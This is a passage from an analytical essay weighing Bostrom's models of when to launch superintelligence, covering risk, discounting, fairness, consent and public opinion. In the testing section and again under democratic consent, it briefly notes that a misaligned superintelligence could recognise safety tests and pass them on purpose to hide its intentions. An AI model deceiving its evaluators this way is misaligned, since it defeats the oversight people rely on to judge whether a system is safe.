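(For a 95 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year, he prints 14.3 years, apparently by mistake. His formula gives 31.4.)

Long delays are best only when the risk is high and safety work makes slow but real progress. If progress is fast, the work is soon done, and if it is very slow, most people now alive will die before the launch becomes much safer. If the risk today is 50 percent, waiting ten years or more isn't worth it at any rate of progress.

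Strangely, this implies that very slow progress on safety is a reason to hurry. If the risk is 50 percent and falls by only 1 percent a year, the model implies that we should go ahead today, despite an even chance that everyone dies. The reasoning is valid if only people now alive count, since they have no other way to get the benefits. It would make no sense to someone who cared about later generations, who could benefit from a century of slow progress.

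Haggstrom is appalled that the paper sometimes favors an immediate launch at a risk as high as 95 percent. In the timing model, this happens only if safety work reduces the risk by less than about 0.06 percent a year. When Bostrom assumes that people care less about the distant future, none of the versions he tabulates favor launching immediately at that level of risk.

### Impatience, better lives and caution

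People often care less about a benefit the later it comes. Bostrom allows for this by reducing the value of each future year by 3 percent for every year of waiting. A remaining lifespan of 1,400 years is then worth about 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. Success therefore makes life 1.8 times as valuable, rather than 35 times. The highest risk worth taking to launch now rather than never falls from 97 percent to 44 percent.

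Discounting lengthens the best delay in the worked example only from 9.4 years to 11.3, but it matters much more if safety work is slow. With a 50 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year, the best plan changes from launching at once to waiting 29 years. If the risk falls by only 0.1 percent a year, the best delay is 142 years, by which time everyone now alive would be dead. At Bostrom's medium rate of 3 percent, discounting leads to delays of decades or centuries whenever the risk is 50 percent or more and falls by between 0.1 and 1 percent a year, although he writes that it rarely leads to very long delays unless the rate is quite high. Many philosophers think it irrational to care less about a year of one's life merely because it comes later, and on that view the undiscounted figures are the ones to use.

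If superintelligence would make life better as well as longer, people have more reason to hurry. Bostrom measures this in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, which weight each year of life by how good it is. If life after the launch is twice as good, the delay in the worked example drops from 11.3 years to 6.7, and if it is ten times as good, to 4.1. But the delay never drops below about 3.6 years, however good that life would be. Once it is good enough, making it even better barely changes the delay, which then depends mainly on people's chance of living to see it. Early in the delay, safety work raises that chance faster than ordinary deaths lower it.

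A better life after the launch can also reverse the effect of discounting. If life is no better than before, impatient people should wait longer because they care less about the additional centuries. If it is twice as good, they should launch sooner because they want the improvement sooner. In Bostrom's worked example, the best delay falls from 7.7 years at a discount rate of 1.5 percent to 5.7 years at 5 percent.

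Most people would also refuse a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. This suggests that a second forty years is worth less to them than the first. Bostrom represents this caution by giving a life of x QALYs a value of x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where a higher γ means more caution, and sets γ at 0.26 based on studies in health economics. Someone with this γ would accept the coin flip only if winning gave them at least 2.55 times as many QALYs as they would otherwise have. With this adjustment, the best delay in the worked example rises from 6.7 to 8.4 years.

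| Version of the worked example (50% risk, falling 10% a year) | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 9.4 years | 19% |
| With a 3% discount rate | 11.3 years | 15% |
| With discounting, and life twice as good after launch | 6.7 years | 25% |
| With discounting, better life and caution | 8.4 years | 21% |

Bostrom's assumption about how cautious people are is one of his weaker ones. It is based on choices about lifespans of ordinary length, and nobody knows whether people would take the same risks to gain centuries of life. Someone who would not risk death on a coin flip, even to triple the value of their remaining life, is more cautious than he assumes and should wait longer.

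### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Nobody can launch superintelligence today, and safety work is unlikely to progress at a constant rate. Bostrom therefore divides the time before launch into two phases. In Phase 1, no system is capable enough to launch, so safety researchers have to study weaker ones. Phase 2 is a deliberate pause between building the system and deploying it widely. He expects a "safety windfall" at the start of the pause, because researchers can test the real system, try to correct its faults and use its abilities to help them. Progress later slows as the easiest problems run out.

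He assumes that risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months of the pause, 25 percent a year for the next year, 5 or 10 percent a year for the next five years, and 2 percent a year from then on. The risk therefore almost halves in the first 1.3 years. In eight scenarios with different assumptions about Phase 1 and about later progress, the best pause ranges from zero to 1.3 years if the risk today is 20 percent, and from 3.6 months to 4.1 years if it is 50 percent.

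These figures are less informative than they look, because many of the best pauses are exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, the times at which Bostrom assumes that progress slows. If the windfall lasted for three years, the best pauses would often be longer. Nobody has measured how long the windfall would last, because there has been no superintelligence to study.

Bostrom also considers what would happen if people could shorten Phase 1. Suppose the risk today is 50 percent, the system would normally take five years to build, and the risk falls by 10 percent a year while it is being built. The risk is 30 percent when the system is ready, and the best pause is then 1.3 years, so the launch comes after 6.3 years with a risk of about 15 percent. If people could build the system immediately, the best plan would be to do so and then pause for about four years, a strategy Bostrom sums up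 as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". They would launch about two years sooner than in the first case, but with a risk of about 20 percent.

But the advice to be slow is far more important here than the advice to be swift. Bostrom's formulas, with 3 percent discounting, life twice as good after launch and his medium level of caution, give the following expected values for four plans, on a scale where the best plan scores 100:

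| | Launch as soon as the system exists | Launch after the best pause |
|---|---|---|
| Take five years to build it | 88 | 99 |
| Build it immediately | 68 | 100 |

Hurrying to build the system improves the outcome by about 1 percent if a pause follows, but makes it 23 percent worse if there is no pause. Hurrying helps more if the system is a long way off. If building it would normally take 20 years, building it immediately and then pausing would improve the outcome by about 24 percent. But if the system is only a few years away, people gain little from hurrying and lose a lot if competition or impatience then prevents them from pausing.

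Bostrom thinks the leading developer is only a few months ahead, so it could not pause for long by itself without being overtaken. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. His model assumes that people can speed up development without making the system itself more dangerous. Careless work or moving staff away from safety would violate that assumption.

The earlier models assume that everyone knows how high the risk is. Bostrom's last model instead starts with seven equally likely risk levels, from 1 percent to 99 percent. Developers test the system each time safety work has removed a fifth of its remaining risk, and a system with a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe has a 20 percent chance of failing the test. Before any test, the average risk is 50 percent. If the developers tested the system immediately, a pass would lower their estimate to about 20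 percent and a failure would raise it to about 80 percent. They would do better to decide based on the results than to fix a date in advance.

Testing can lead to an earlier or a later launch. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, it lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3.0 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. In another, it shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years, because developers who see good results no longer have to wait as a precaution, and the risk rises from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. The expected value rises by less than 3 percent in both.

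These gains depend on dangerous systems failing the tests more often than safe ones. Haggstrom, in criticizing Amodei, points out that a misaligned superintelligence may understand its situation well enough to hide its intentions. If it could recognize a test and pass it on purpose, good results would encourage developers to launch it but wouldn't show that it was safe. Bostrom adds that testing has little value if the people in charge won't change their plans in response to the results.

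A medical breakthrough before superintelligence is launched would be a good reason to wait longer. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will slow by 90 percent within five years, even without superintelligence. They could then wait 50 years for a much safer launch, with a lower risk of dying first than they now face over ten years. He does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, though it would change his results more than many of the refinements he models in detail. He thinks death rates are more likely to rise than fall around the time superintelligence becomes possible, because new medicines need long trials, while weaker AI might already help people make weapons or start wars.

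A commenter on LessWrong, the online forum where Bostrom posted the paper, argued that brain preservation was a better option than haste. Bostrom agreed that progress in preservation would justify a longer delay, and thought progress in slowing ageing would be better still. He thinks there is a fair chance that current preservation methods already work, but that the social obstacles to their wide use are formidable.

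### Do people die as fast as the model assumes?

The timing model has a more basic problem than any of these uncertainties. Bostrom treats an average of 40 remaining years of life as a one in 40, or 2.5 percent, chance of dying each year. The actual death rate is lower because most people die when they are old, and most of the world's population is not old. A rate of 2.5 percent would mean more than 200 million deaths next year, over three times the actual figure of about 62 million, or 0.75 percent of the population. In the worked example, 21 percent of the people now alive die during the 9.4-year delay, but at the current death rate only about 7 percent would.

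The model overestimates how many people die during a short delay, so it makes waiting look worse than it is. If the formula uses a death rate of 0.75 percent, the best delay in the worked example rises from 9.4 years to about 20, and the risk at launch falls from 19 percent to 6 percent. For someone who thinks the risk today is 20 percent, the best delay rises from eight months to about 11 years.

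But 0.75 percent is too low for a delay this long, because the people now alive will age while they wait and a larger share of them will die each year. If their death rate stayed at 0.75 percent, they would live another 133 years on average. The answer therefore lies between 9.4 and 20 years. When the death rate changes over time, the formula still works with the rate at the time of launch. For example, if 1.25 percent of the people now alive were dying each year by then, the best delay would be about 15 years and the risk at launch would be 10 percent.

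This correction weakens the case for hurrying when the risk is moderate and safety research is making progress. Even with the lower death rate, though, launching at once is still best if the risk today is 5 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. The correction does not affect the choice between launching now and never launching, which depends only on how many years people have left on average.

The figure of 1,400 years is arbitrary, as one LessWrong commenter pointed out, but it makes little difference to the timing. If a successful launch made people immortal, the best delay in the worked example would be 9.1 years instead of 9.4. If success added only 20 years, however, the best delay would be about 19.5 years, even at Bostrom's high death rate.

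The group "now alive" also changes over time. In 15 years, it will include children who do not exist yet, most of whom will be able to wait much longer. Suppose people today plan to launch when the risk falls to 10 percent. If births keep the population's death rate at 0.75 percent, the people alive on the planned date will do better to wait about five more years, until the risk falls to 6 percent. They need not keep postponing forever, because safety work will eventually reduce the risk enough. But Bostrom worries that if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each group might find its own reasons to delay.

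### What people care about besides their own survival

Bostrom's models give no weight to anyone born in the future. In the comments on Bostrom's post, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, imagined everyone in the world becoming infertile but otherwise living out a happy life. He thought almost any politician would call this a terrible catastrophe, yet Bostrom's models would not count it as a loss. He also argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on very slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

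Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth about ethics. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that it is useful to work out what each part implies. In earlier papers he had done the same for the impersonal view, which he considers even further from how governments make decisions. Governments spend much more on people now alive than on storing nuclear waste safely or preventing climate change, and often leave debts for later generations to pay.

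These are good reasons to write the paper, but they do not address the point about infertility. As Habryka said, caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none. Another commenter cited a survey in which people who were asked directly did not find human extinction uniquely bad. That suggests most people do not give future generations the enormous weight that some philosophers do, but they may still give them some.

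Even a modest concern for the future would justify a much longer delay. In the basic version of the worked example, if people were willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely, they could wait almost 20 years instead of 9.4 and launch with a risk of about 6 percent instead of 19. A long delay reduces their life expectancy only modestly, because the greater chance of a successful launch partly offsets the deaths the delay causes.

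The models also leave out much of what living people want. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, noted in the same discussion that people want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. A person-affecting view could include all of these wishes, because they belong to people who already exist. Bostrom had considered the first in his paper and thought it roughly cancels out, because grandparents might accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake, but grandchildren might want to hurry for their grandparents' sake. He agreed that the wish for the world not to end belongs in a fuller analysis. He thought AI could help people understand the world by explaining things better, and noted that most people already do not understand the technology around them.

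Haggstrom objects that the cancelling works only among people who are already alive. People in the distant future have no reason of their own to want us to hurry, so concern for them would mostly favor caution. He also guesses that ordinary people, asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept in exchange for living to 1,000, would not answer 95 percent, 20 percent or even 1 percent, but would find the question absurd. He has no survey to support this, and people might answer differently if they were seriously ill or had thought about it for longer. But he says that overriding their wishes on the grounds that they are confused would be a form of paternalism, and he faults the paper for ignoring consent.

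Part of the dispute is about how Bostrom presents his results. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Haggstrom considers Bostrom's policy recommendations reckless, and calls the paper's restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" that would let Bostrom disown them. Kulveit expected people to quote the surgery comparison and the nautical motto as general support for acceleration. Bostrom conceded that this was plausible, and said the same was true of much of his other writing.

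It is easy to read parts of the paper this way. Bostrom writes in the introduction to the version on his website that it becomes "clear" that our life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon. In the forum version, he writes only that this becomes "plausible", which is easier to defend because the results depend so much on the assumptions.

### What an average can hide

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the catastrophe probability can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that a launch would kill. One LessWrong commenter saw a serious problem with this. A machine that was certain to kill 97 percent of people, chosen at random, and let the rest live for another 1,400 years would give people the same life expectancy as a launch with a 97 percent chance of killing everyone and a 3 percent chance of saving everyone. Most people would find switching on the machine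 monstrous. Yet the launch seems even worse to anyone who cares about humanity's future, because the machine would leave survivors who could have children.

The same comparison applies at lower risks. In the basic version of the worked example, the best plan is to launch with a 19 percent chance of killing everyone. By the model's standards, that is exactly as good as killing 19 percent of people for certain to give the others 1,400 years each. Adding caution does not change this, because Bostrom applies it to the length and quality of each person's life, and each person's prospects are the same in both cases.

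Bostrom replied that he had not claimed a 97 percent risk was acceptable, only that taking it would raise life expectancy under the assumptions of his simplest model. He also suggested two reasons to treat the cases differently. Killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technological progress to continue. Although a lottery gives everyone an equal chance, it also leaves some people dead and others with 1,400 years of life, which people who care about equality might find unfair.

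The point about equality is reasonable, but it is a reason to prefer a gamble in which everyone may die, and someone would have to weigh it against humanity's survival. The distinction between killing and allowing progress to continue is less convincing. A company that launches a system it believes has a 19 percent chance of killing everyone knowingly risks killing billions of people, most of whom would otherwise have lived for decades, which is different from standing by while technology advances.

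## Is it fair to impose the risk on everyone, or to make the dying wait?

An average life expectancy for everyone now alive does not show the conflict between old and young people. A 90-year-old with heart failure will probably die within a few years, so a cure that arrives in a decade would come too late for her. Her ten-year-old great-grandson can wait for a safer launch and has much more to lose from a reckless one, so no single date is best for both of them. A launch on any date would also endanger billions of people who never agreed to it.

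### The claim of the worst off

Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally want superintelligence sooner than people who are comfortable and secure. They have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds, and the old and sick may not live long enough to benefit from a later, safer launch.

His timing formula shows how much people's interests can differ. Suppose the risk is 50 percent today and falls by 10 percent a year. Someone who can expect to live another 60 years does best if the launch comes in 12.7 years, when the risk has fallen to 13 percent. Someone with five years left does best if it happens today, and would want it today even at a risk of 65 percent. If everyone waited 12.7 years, that person would have an 8 percent chance of living to see the launch.

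Bostrom combines this conflict with *prioritarianism*, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. $100 usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one, but Bostrom imagines a rich person who has run out of cash and needs a taxi home, and so would benefit just as much. A prioritarian would still rather give the money to the poor person. Prioritarians likewise give extra weight to years of life that go to badly off people, which makes the best launch date earlier.

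To see how large the effect might be, suppose a tenth of the population has five years left to live, everyone else has 60, and the risk is as before. If everyone's years count equally, the formula gives a best delay of 11.6 years. If the first group's years count three times as much, the best delay drops to 8 years, and the risk at launch rises from about 15 percent to 22 percent. Nine-tenths of the population would face an extra 7 percentage points of risk, mainly for the benefit of the other tenth.

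Bostrom argues that people in poor countries tend to have less time left to live than people in rich ones, even though they are younger on average. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries, and the difference in age only partly offsets this. He is replying to the possible objection that poverty weakens the argument because young people can wait.

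A more serious problem is that Bostrom identifies the worst off by asking how people would fare without superintelligence. Prioritarians disagree about whether to judge this by people's prospects, as he does, or by the lives they end up with. If a launch kills everyone, a five-year-old will have had five years of life, far less than most of the people who would die waiting for a cure. Someone who gives extra weight to the lives that turn out worst has a special reason to avoid that outcome, and might want a longer delay than someone who weighs everyone equally.

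### Who has had too little life?

Even a prioritarian who looks only at prospects has to decide whether the old are worse off than the young. Bostrom considers four ways of counting:

| What makes someone worse off | Who gets priority | Effect on the best date |
|---|---|---|
| Having fewer years left | The old | Sooner |
| Having lived fewer years so far | The young | Later |
| Having a shorter lifespan in total | In rich countries, mostly older people, according to Bostrom | Sooner |
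| Not having reached about 70 (the "full cup" view) | The young | Significantly later |

Bostrom rejects judging people's claims by how many years they have already lived. Suppose a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have a genetic disease that will kill each of them at 30, and a doctor has one dose of a drug that would let either live to 50. It seems wrong that the 10-year-old should have the stronger claim merely because he has lived fewer years. Bostrom thinks their claims are equal, or perhaps that the 20-year-old's is stronger. Comparing total lifespans gives the more plausible answer that their claims are equal, since both would otherwise die at 30.

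But total lifespan gives weaker support for haste than Bostrom suggests. He expects young people in rich countries to live longer than their elders because they will benefit from decades of medical progress, and he estimates that people now around 80 will have the shortest total lifespans. That age seems too high, because someone who has reached 80 in a rich country can expect to live almost to 90, whereas at today's death rates a 50-year-old would typically die in their early eighties. Unless medicine improves quickly, the people with the shortest expected lifespans may be middle-aged, and they can wait longer than the very old. Bostrom adds that high infant mortality complicates the pattern in poor countries.

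The *full cup* view is that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living much longer is no great benefit, as if a person could hold only so much life. Most of the centuries that superintelligence might add would then be worth little, although better health and prosperity would still count. The old have already had their 70 years and would lose little in a failed launch, but the young could lose much of theirs, so their interest in waiting would dominate.

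Bostrom thinks the full cup view confuses old age with the things that usually accompany it. People who see little point in living to 100 may be imagining pain, loneliness and failing abilities. If superintelligence gave them back their youthful health, and their friends and family could expect to stay around too, he sees no reason for another year to lose its value just because they have already lived 70. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health, and the people who made decisions for them underestimated how reluctant they were to give up time. A year later, the surviving patients were willing to give up even less.

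Bostrom's point about health is a good answer to anyone who thinks that later years are worth little in themselves. The hospital study is less helpful, because a patient can badly want to live and still think that a 20-year-old has a stronger claim to the only available liver. This judgment reflects what bioethicists call *fair innings*, the idea that everyone should get a normal lifespan before anyone gets extra. Bostrom distinguishes it from the full cup view in a footnote, and his argument that later years can be good does not refute it. Someone who believes in fair innings can agree that an 85-year-old would enjoy another century and still object to risking a child's life to provide it.

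However, the fair innings argument does not always favor the young. Bostrom points out that if people normally lived to 500, a fair share of life would presumably be longer too. Someone who died at 85, a year before a successful launch, would then seem to have missed most of a normal lifespan.

### Jumping the bridge

A year before he criticized Bostrom for ignoring consent, Häggström (2025) asked readers of *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* to imagine riding in a taxi with their two closest relatives. A bridge ahead is starting to lift, and the driver asks whether he should try to jump it. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5. Altman was risking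 far more lives without a reliable estimate of the danger, and unlike the driver, he had not asked the people he was putting at risk.

GPT-5 came out that month and caused no catastrophe, but a good outcome does not show that the gamble was acceptable. Häggström cites the first nuclear test, in 1945, as a precedent. Physicists had considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and thought it very unlikely, yet in a report dated 1946 they still called further work on the question "highly desirable". We now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire, but the people who ordered the test did not know that for certain.

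Häggström's comparison captures the problem of consent better than the size of the benefit. Saving five minutes is trivial, whereas superintelligence might save millions of lives a year. If a passenger were having a heart attack and the hospital were across the bridge, many families would tell the driver to jump. That case is closer to how Bostrom sees our situation, but the decision would still be up to the family.

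Bostrom's own comparison with surgery has the same implication. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, doctors generally may not intervene substantially in a competent adult's body without informed and voluntary consent, even to help the patient. A surgeon would be acting wrongly by operating on an unwilling patient, even if the operation would raise the patient's life expectancy.

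### The Faust parameter

Häggström accepts that some risks are too small to worry about, but the threshold is hard to set. Even a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 deaths on average. He does not think this calculation settles the matter, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can lead to absurd conclusions. He declines to name a limit, but says it would be far below the present risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. He also says developers should have to show that the danger is small before they release anything.

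In *Should GPT exist?*, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, defined a person's *Faust parameter* as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own might be as high as 2 percent. Häggström describes a somewhat different bargain, presenting the 2 percent as Aaronson's limit for continuing AI development in general, justified partly by the hope that AI will protect us from other dangers.

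Some readers took the 2 percent for Aaronson's estimate of the actual risk. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he explained that it was not, but then also gave about 2 percent as his estimate of the probability that the race to build generative AI would play a central role in human extinction. He thought the race at least as likely to play a central role in saving humanity. Later, in *On being wrong about AI*, he joked that he had arrived at the estimate by taking the geometric mean of the 50 percent that seemed sane to his friends most worried about AI and the 0.1 percent that seemed sane to everyone else.

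A limit of 2 percent also offers little protection unless it covers the whole series of releases. Häggström points out that if 2 percent is acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably be acceptable for GPT-6, and for every new version of Claude and Gemini. The chance of surviving n such releases is 0.98 to the power n, which first falls below half at 35 releases, when it is 49.3 percent. To keep the total risk over 35 releases to 2 percent, each one could carry a risk of only about 0.06 percent, or one in 1,700.

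This calculation assumes that each release carries an independent risk, but the risks may have a common cause. If there is a 2 percent chance that the whole current approach to building AI is deadly, and otherwise every release is safe, then 35 releases together carry a risk of 2 percent. The total risk is probably somewhere between the two estimates, because each new system is more capable than the last and could fail in ways that earlier ones could not. A company that considers only its next release will underestimate the risk it is asking everyone to accept.

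### From a veto to a vote

Someone with a Faust parameter of 2 percent may be entitled to gamble with their own life, but a launch would also risk the lives of people whose limit is zero. If everyone had to give informed consent, as patients do, a single refusal would stop the launch. Häggström notes that this rule would also prohibit almost any project that affects many people, and would have prevented much of the technological progress that made the world rich. He cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who argues that anything weaker should not be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

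Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent. He wants elections in which the risk from AI is a central issue and voters understand it well. In *Full speed ahead* he suggests requiring, at minimum, the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

Majority approval is more workable than a universal veto, but a majority cannot consent on behalf of the minority. If 60 percent of people voted to launch, the other 40 percent would still face a risk of death against their will. Democracies do impose risks on people who voted against them, for instance by building roads and power stations. But those risks are usually small, and a government that gets the decision wrong can change course or compensate the people it harmed, which would be impossible after human extinction. That is a reason to demand much more than a bare majority and a much lower risk than Bostrom's models would allow.

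Voters also could not be fully informed, since nobody can tell them what the risk is. Häggström doubts that safety tests will reveal it, because a sufficiently capable system could deceive its testers. A well-informed electorate might still agree to go ahead, but without knowing how great the danger was.

### Killing and letting die

Delay also affects people without their consent. A woman who dies of cancer during a moratorium may never have had a say in it, and might gladly have accepted the risk. When people ask who gave OpenAI the right to release language models, Aaronson replies that one could just as well ask who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to release the printing press or electric power, and what right anyone would have to take AI away now.

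Opponents of haste can answer that doing harm is morally worse than allowing it. Most people think it is worse to push someone into a river than to fail to pull them out. Similarly, a developer who launches a system that kills everyone has done harm, whereas a developer who waits has only failed to save the people who die of disease in the meantime. If killing is worse than letting die, a death caused by a launch should count for more than a death during a delay, and the break-even calculations, which treat the two as equal, are too favorable to haste.

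The distinction between causing harm and allowing it clearly favors a company that chooses to wait, but it less clearly favors a government that makes everyone wait. Someone who stops a bystander from throwing a rope to a drowning man does more than let him drown, and a ban on superintelligence would similarly stop others from trying to save the dying. But we do stop rescuers who endanger other people. A police officer may stop an ambulance from speeding through a crowded square, even if the patient inside then dies. If the danger from superintelligence is serious, a ban is more like stopping the ambulance than stopping the bystander.

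Unlike the people in the square, who gain nothing if the ambulance gets through, almost everyone might gain from a successful launch. A supporter of haste could therefore argue that people would agree to the risk if they thought clearly about their own interests. Doctors use similar reasoning to treat an unconscious patient in an emergency, but they do so because they cannot ask the patient, whereas it is possible to ask the public about AI.

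Consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, usually deny that killing is worse than letting die. People who accept the distinction can disagree about how much it matters, and few would let an unlimited number of people die to avoid a tiny chance of killing someone. The distinction makes a launch harder to justify, but it does not rule one out at every level of risk.

### What people want

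Recent American polls suggest that few people want AI to move faster. The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that in February 2026, 63 percent of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports almost the same result from late September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

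Two organizations asked more directly about policy. The Future of Life Institute, which had organized the 2023 open letter asking for a pause, published the poll *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* in October 2025. In it, 64 percent wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe, while 5 percent wanted development "as quickly as possible". For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute had voters choose between pairs of policies.

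| Poll | Who answered | What they were choosing between | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | US adults | AI is advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 2,140 US adults from a probability-based panel | AI in the US is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace | 64% too fast, about a quarter about right, 8% too slowly |
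| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely US voters from opt-in online panels | A ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same voters | Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on more powerful systems | 66% standards, 21% ban |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same voters | Agree or disagree that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it | 82% agree, 8% disagree |

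These answers depend heavily on the alternatives offered. Respondents prefer a ban to no rules, and safety standards to a ban, both by wide margins. Yet 82 percent agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show they can control it, which in practice might amount to a moratorium. People tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, so the forced choices are probably a better guide than the 82 percent.

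The polls are good evidence that Americans have not consented to a race. They are weaker evidence of how Americans would weigh the risk of catastrophe against deaths during a delay, because someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may be worried about something else. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes a Minnesota truck driver whose main concern is losing his job to self-driving trucks. Americans are also only about 4 percent of the world's population, far short of the global majority that Häggström wants.

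Older voters, who supposedly have the most to gain from haste, were the most worried about AI, which fits poorly with the prioritarian argument. The AI Policy Institute found that 73 percent of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41 percent of those aged 18 to 34. This pattern may not last, because Gallup (2026) found that attitudes toward AI had cooled most sharply among young adults.

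Bostrom anticipates such a mismatch. Old people may think AI is more dangerous than young people do, doubt that life afterwards would be much better, care about their grandchildren, or misjudge their own interests. Any of these could explain the poll, and people can be more concerned than excited without wanting a later date. Still, it is odd to hurry for the sake of the old if they would rather wait. If they are mistaken about the facts, supporters of haste should try to persuade them first.

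### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute also published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, the October 2025 call for a moratorium. Its signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and Apple's cofounder Steve Wozniak. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) report in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that the moratorium would end only with broad scientific agreement on safety and "strong public buy-in".

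Roussel and colleagues, two of whom are affiliated with the institute, say that a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborates the institute's finding of 64 percent support for waiting until superintelligence is safe. But in that poll, from 2023, 61 percent of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity, which a person can believe and still oppose a ban.

The two conditions could conflict. If scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe but the public still opposed it, the prohibition would continue even as people died of diseases that superintelligence could cure. But if collective consent is necessary for building superintelligence, it ought to be necessary for prohibiting it too, since the prohibition also decides matters of life and death for everyone. The AI Policy Institute's results suggest that Americans would accept a ban if the only alternative were no regulation, but would prefer to let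 development continue under strict rules.

Critics of the Statement have mostly objected to its consequences. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, which warned that an American ban would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". If China went ahead, Americans would face the danger anyway, and their votes would not have protected them.

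### May company heads set the pace?

For now, the heads of a few companies make most of the decisions about how fast to go, and they know about the danger. Häggström notes that Altman has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and that in 2023 Amodei put the risk of disaster at 10 to 25 percent. One explanation Häggström considers is that they continue because they believe somebody else will build superintelligence if they do not. He replies that this may explain their behavior but does not excuse it, since a race results when everyone reasons that way.

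When Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026, Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) says he believes Amodei's concern is sincere but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He argues that each part of Amodei's plan would benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise the plan whenever it became inconvenient. He also observes that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone Anthropic's stock market listing.

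Karpf's main example is Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Bank supervisors are there by law and are backed by the threat of heavy fines. Evaluators who depend on a company's permission would have no such power. If they were paid a fraction of what the company's engineers earned, many would eventually apply for jobs at the company they were supposed to check.

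This is a strong objection to relying on voluntary promises, but it does not show that a company does wrong by slowing down. No company needs the public's permission to hold back a product it considers dangerous. The lack of consent matters most when a company presses ahead, because that decision exposes other people to the risk. An agreement among all the leading companies to slow down would be a harder case, because it could delay cures for everyone, and patients could not vote the executives out.

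Governments have that kind of accountability, but many Americans do not trust them with AI either. AP-NORC found that 39 percent of adults thought neither major party would handle it well. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67 percent disapproved of how President Trump was dealing with AI, and that he opposed a slowdown because he feared it would give China an advantage.

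## If all future generations count, does safety always matter more than speed?

People who have not been born have no say in a launch, yet on an impersonal view they may be almost everyone the decision affects. A failed launch would prevent all of their lives, which is a reason for caution. But with so many lives at stake, waiting can also look very wasteful.

### Astronomical waste

Almost none of the energy that stars now give off supports anyone. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many lives go unlived as a result. He considered the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, which people might one day settle. If each of its roughly ten trillion stars could support ten billion people, it could hold 10^23 people at once (a one followed by 23 zeros). If people live for a century, each century of delay in settling it means 10^23 lives are never lived.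 A century has about three billion seconds, so the loss is more than ten trillion lives a second.

This is Bostrom's cautious estimate. The loss is far larger if minds can run on computers and their lives count. He supposes that one star could power 10^42 operations a second and that a human brain performs about 10^17, so each star could support 10^25 minds. On these assumptions, each second of delay loses roughly 10^29 potential lives.

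A utilitarian wants as much total well-being as possible. Bostrom thinks this makes preventing extinction more important than settling space sooner, because extinction would lose the whole future and a delay only a small part of it. Even so, by the utilitarian standard, settling space one second sooner seems to do more good than almost any charity could.

If a successful civilization would last a billion equally good years, raising its chance of existing by one percentage point is worth ten million of those years. A delay would have to last at least that long to cancel that gain. The delays we could realistically cause last years or decades, so Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk should be a utilitarian's "priority number one, two, three and four".

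On the same assumptions, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it improves humanity's chances by one in a billion, or a ten-millionth of a percentage point. The break-even figure was 0.75 percentage points, 7.5 million times larger, when only deaths among people now alive counted.

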